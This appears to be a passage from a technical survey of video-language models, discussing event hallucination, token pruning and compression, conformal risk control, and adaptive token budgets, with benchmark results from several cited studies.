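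Descriptions are harder because two accurate descriptions of the kitchen clip will rarely use the same words. A video version would have to compare the events they report. It would also need a confidence score for each event, since a description can be right about the eggs and wrong about the phone.

A guarantee against event hallucination itself would need labelled videos and another option for the system, such as declining to answer. Conformal risk control works only if some setting brings the loss within the limit, and using all the tokens isn't enough. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 37% of EventHallusion's yes/no questions wrong even without pruning. With a 2% limit, the system might have to decline often.

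### Training with compression and budgets that follow the content

Two other approaches could reduce the damage from compression, but the studies of them don't test for event hallucination either. One is to train the model on compressed video so that this kind of input is familiar. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the required format. It uses the tokens saved by compression to raise the number of frames from 16 to 96.

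Most of the benefit came from the extra frames. They raised the accuracy of a model trained without compression by an average of 3.7 points across nine benchmarks. Training with compression and 96 frames added another 0.8 points, more than half of it from one benchmark, MLVU. None of the nine benchmarks tests whether the model invents events. The reward also gives a lucky guess the same credit as an answer based on the video, so training could teach the model to guess better when the evidence is missing.

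The other approach gives each video its own budget. Regmi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Aware Adaptive Token Pruning for Video-Language Models*, measure how repetitive a video is from the correlations between its tokens. They compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation each independent pattern explains, and fit the curve

λ_n = A · e^(−αn)

to the 32 largest. In a repetitive video a few patterns explain nearly everything, so the eigenvalues fall quickly and α is large. The share of tokens to keep is κ/α, where κ sets the average budget. With κ at 0.016, a video with an α of 0.16 keeps 10% of its tokens and one with an α of 0.08 keeps 20%.

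When the budget varied between videos and averaged 10% of tokens, a model judge accepted 76.75% of LLaVA-Video-7B's answers on a captioning benchmark, compared with 69.27% when every video had the same budget. The score doesn't distinguish inventions from omissions. *FoveaTree* also varies the number of tokens with the content, but each short stretch of video has a fixed maximum, so a busy moment can't use tokens left over from a quiet one.

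Neither method's budget accounts for how much evidence a question needs. The kitchen clip is mostly still, so Regmi and colleagues' formula would probably give it few tokens, although a question about the phone depends on eight of them. Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget on images. On POPE at the 2% limit, a budget based on how well the kept tokens covered the picture used 0.70 to 0.77 of the unpruned model's compute, about twice as much as one based on the model's confidence in its first answer.
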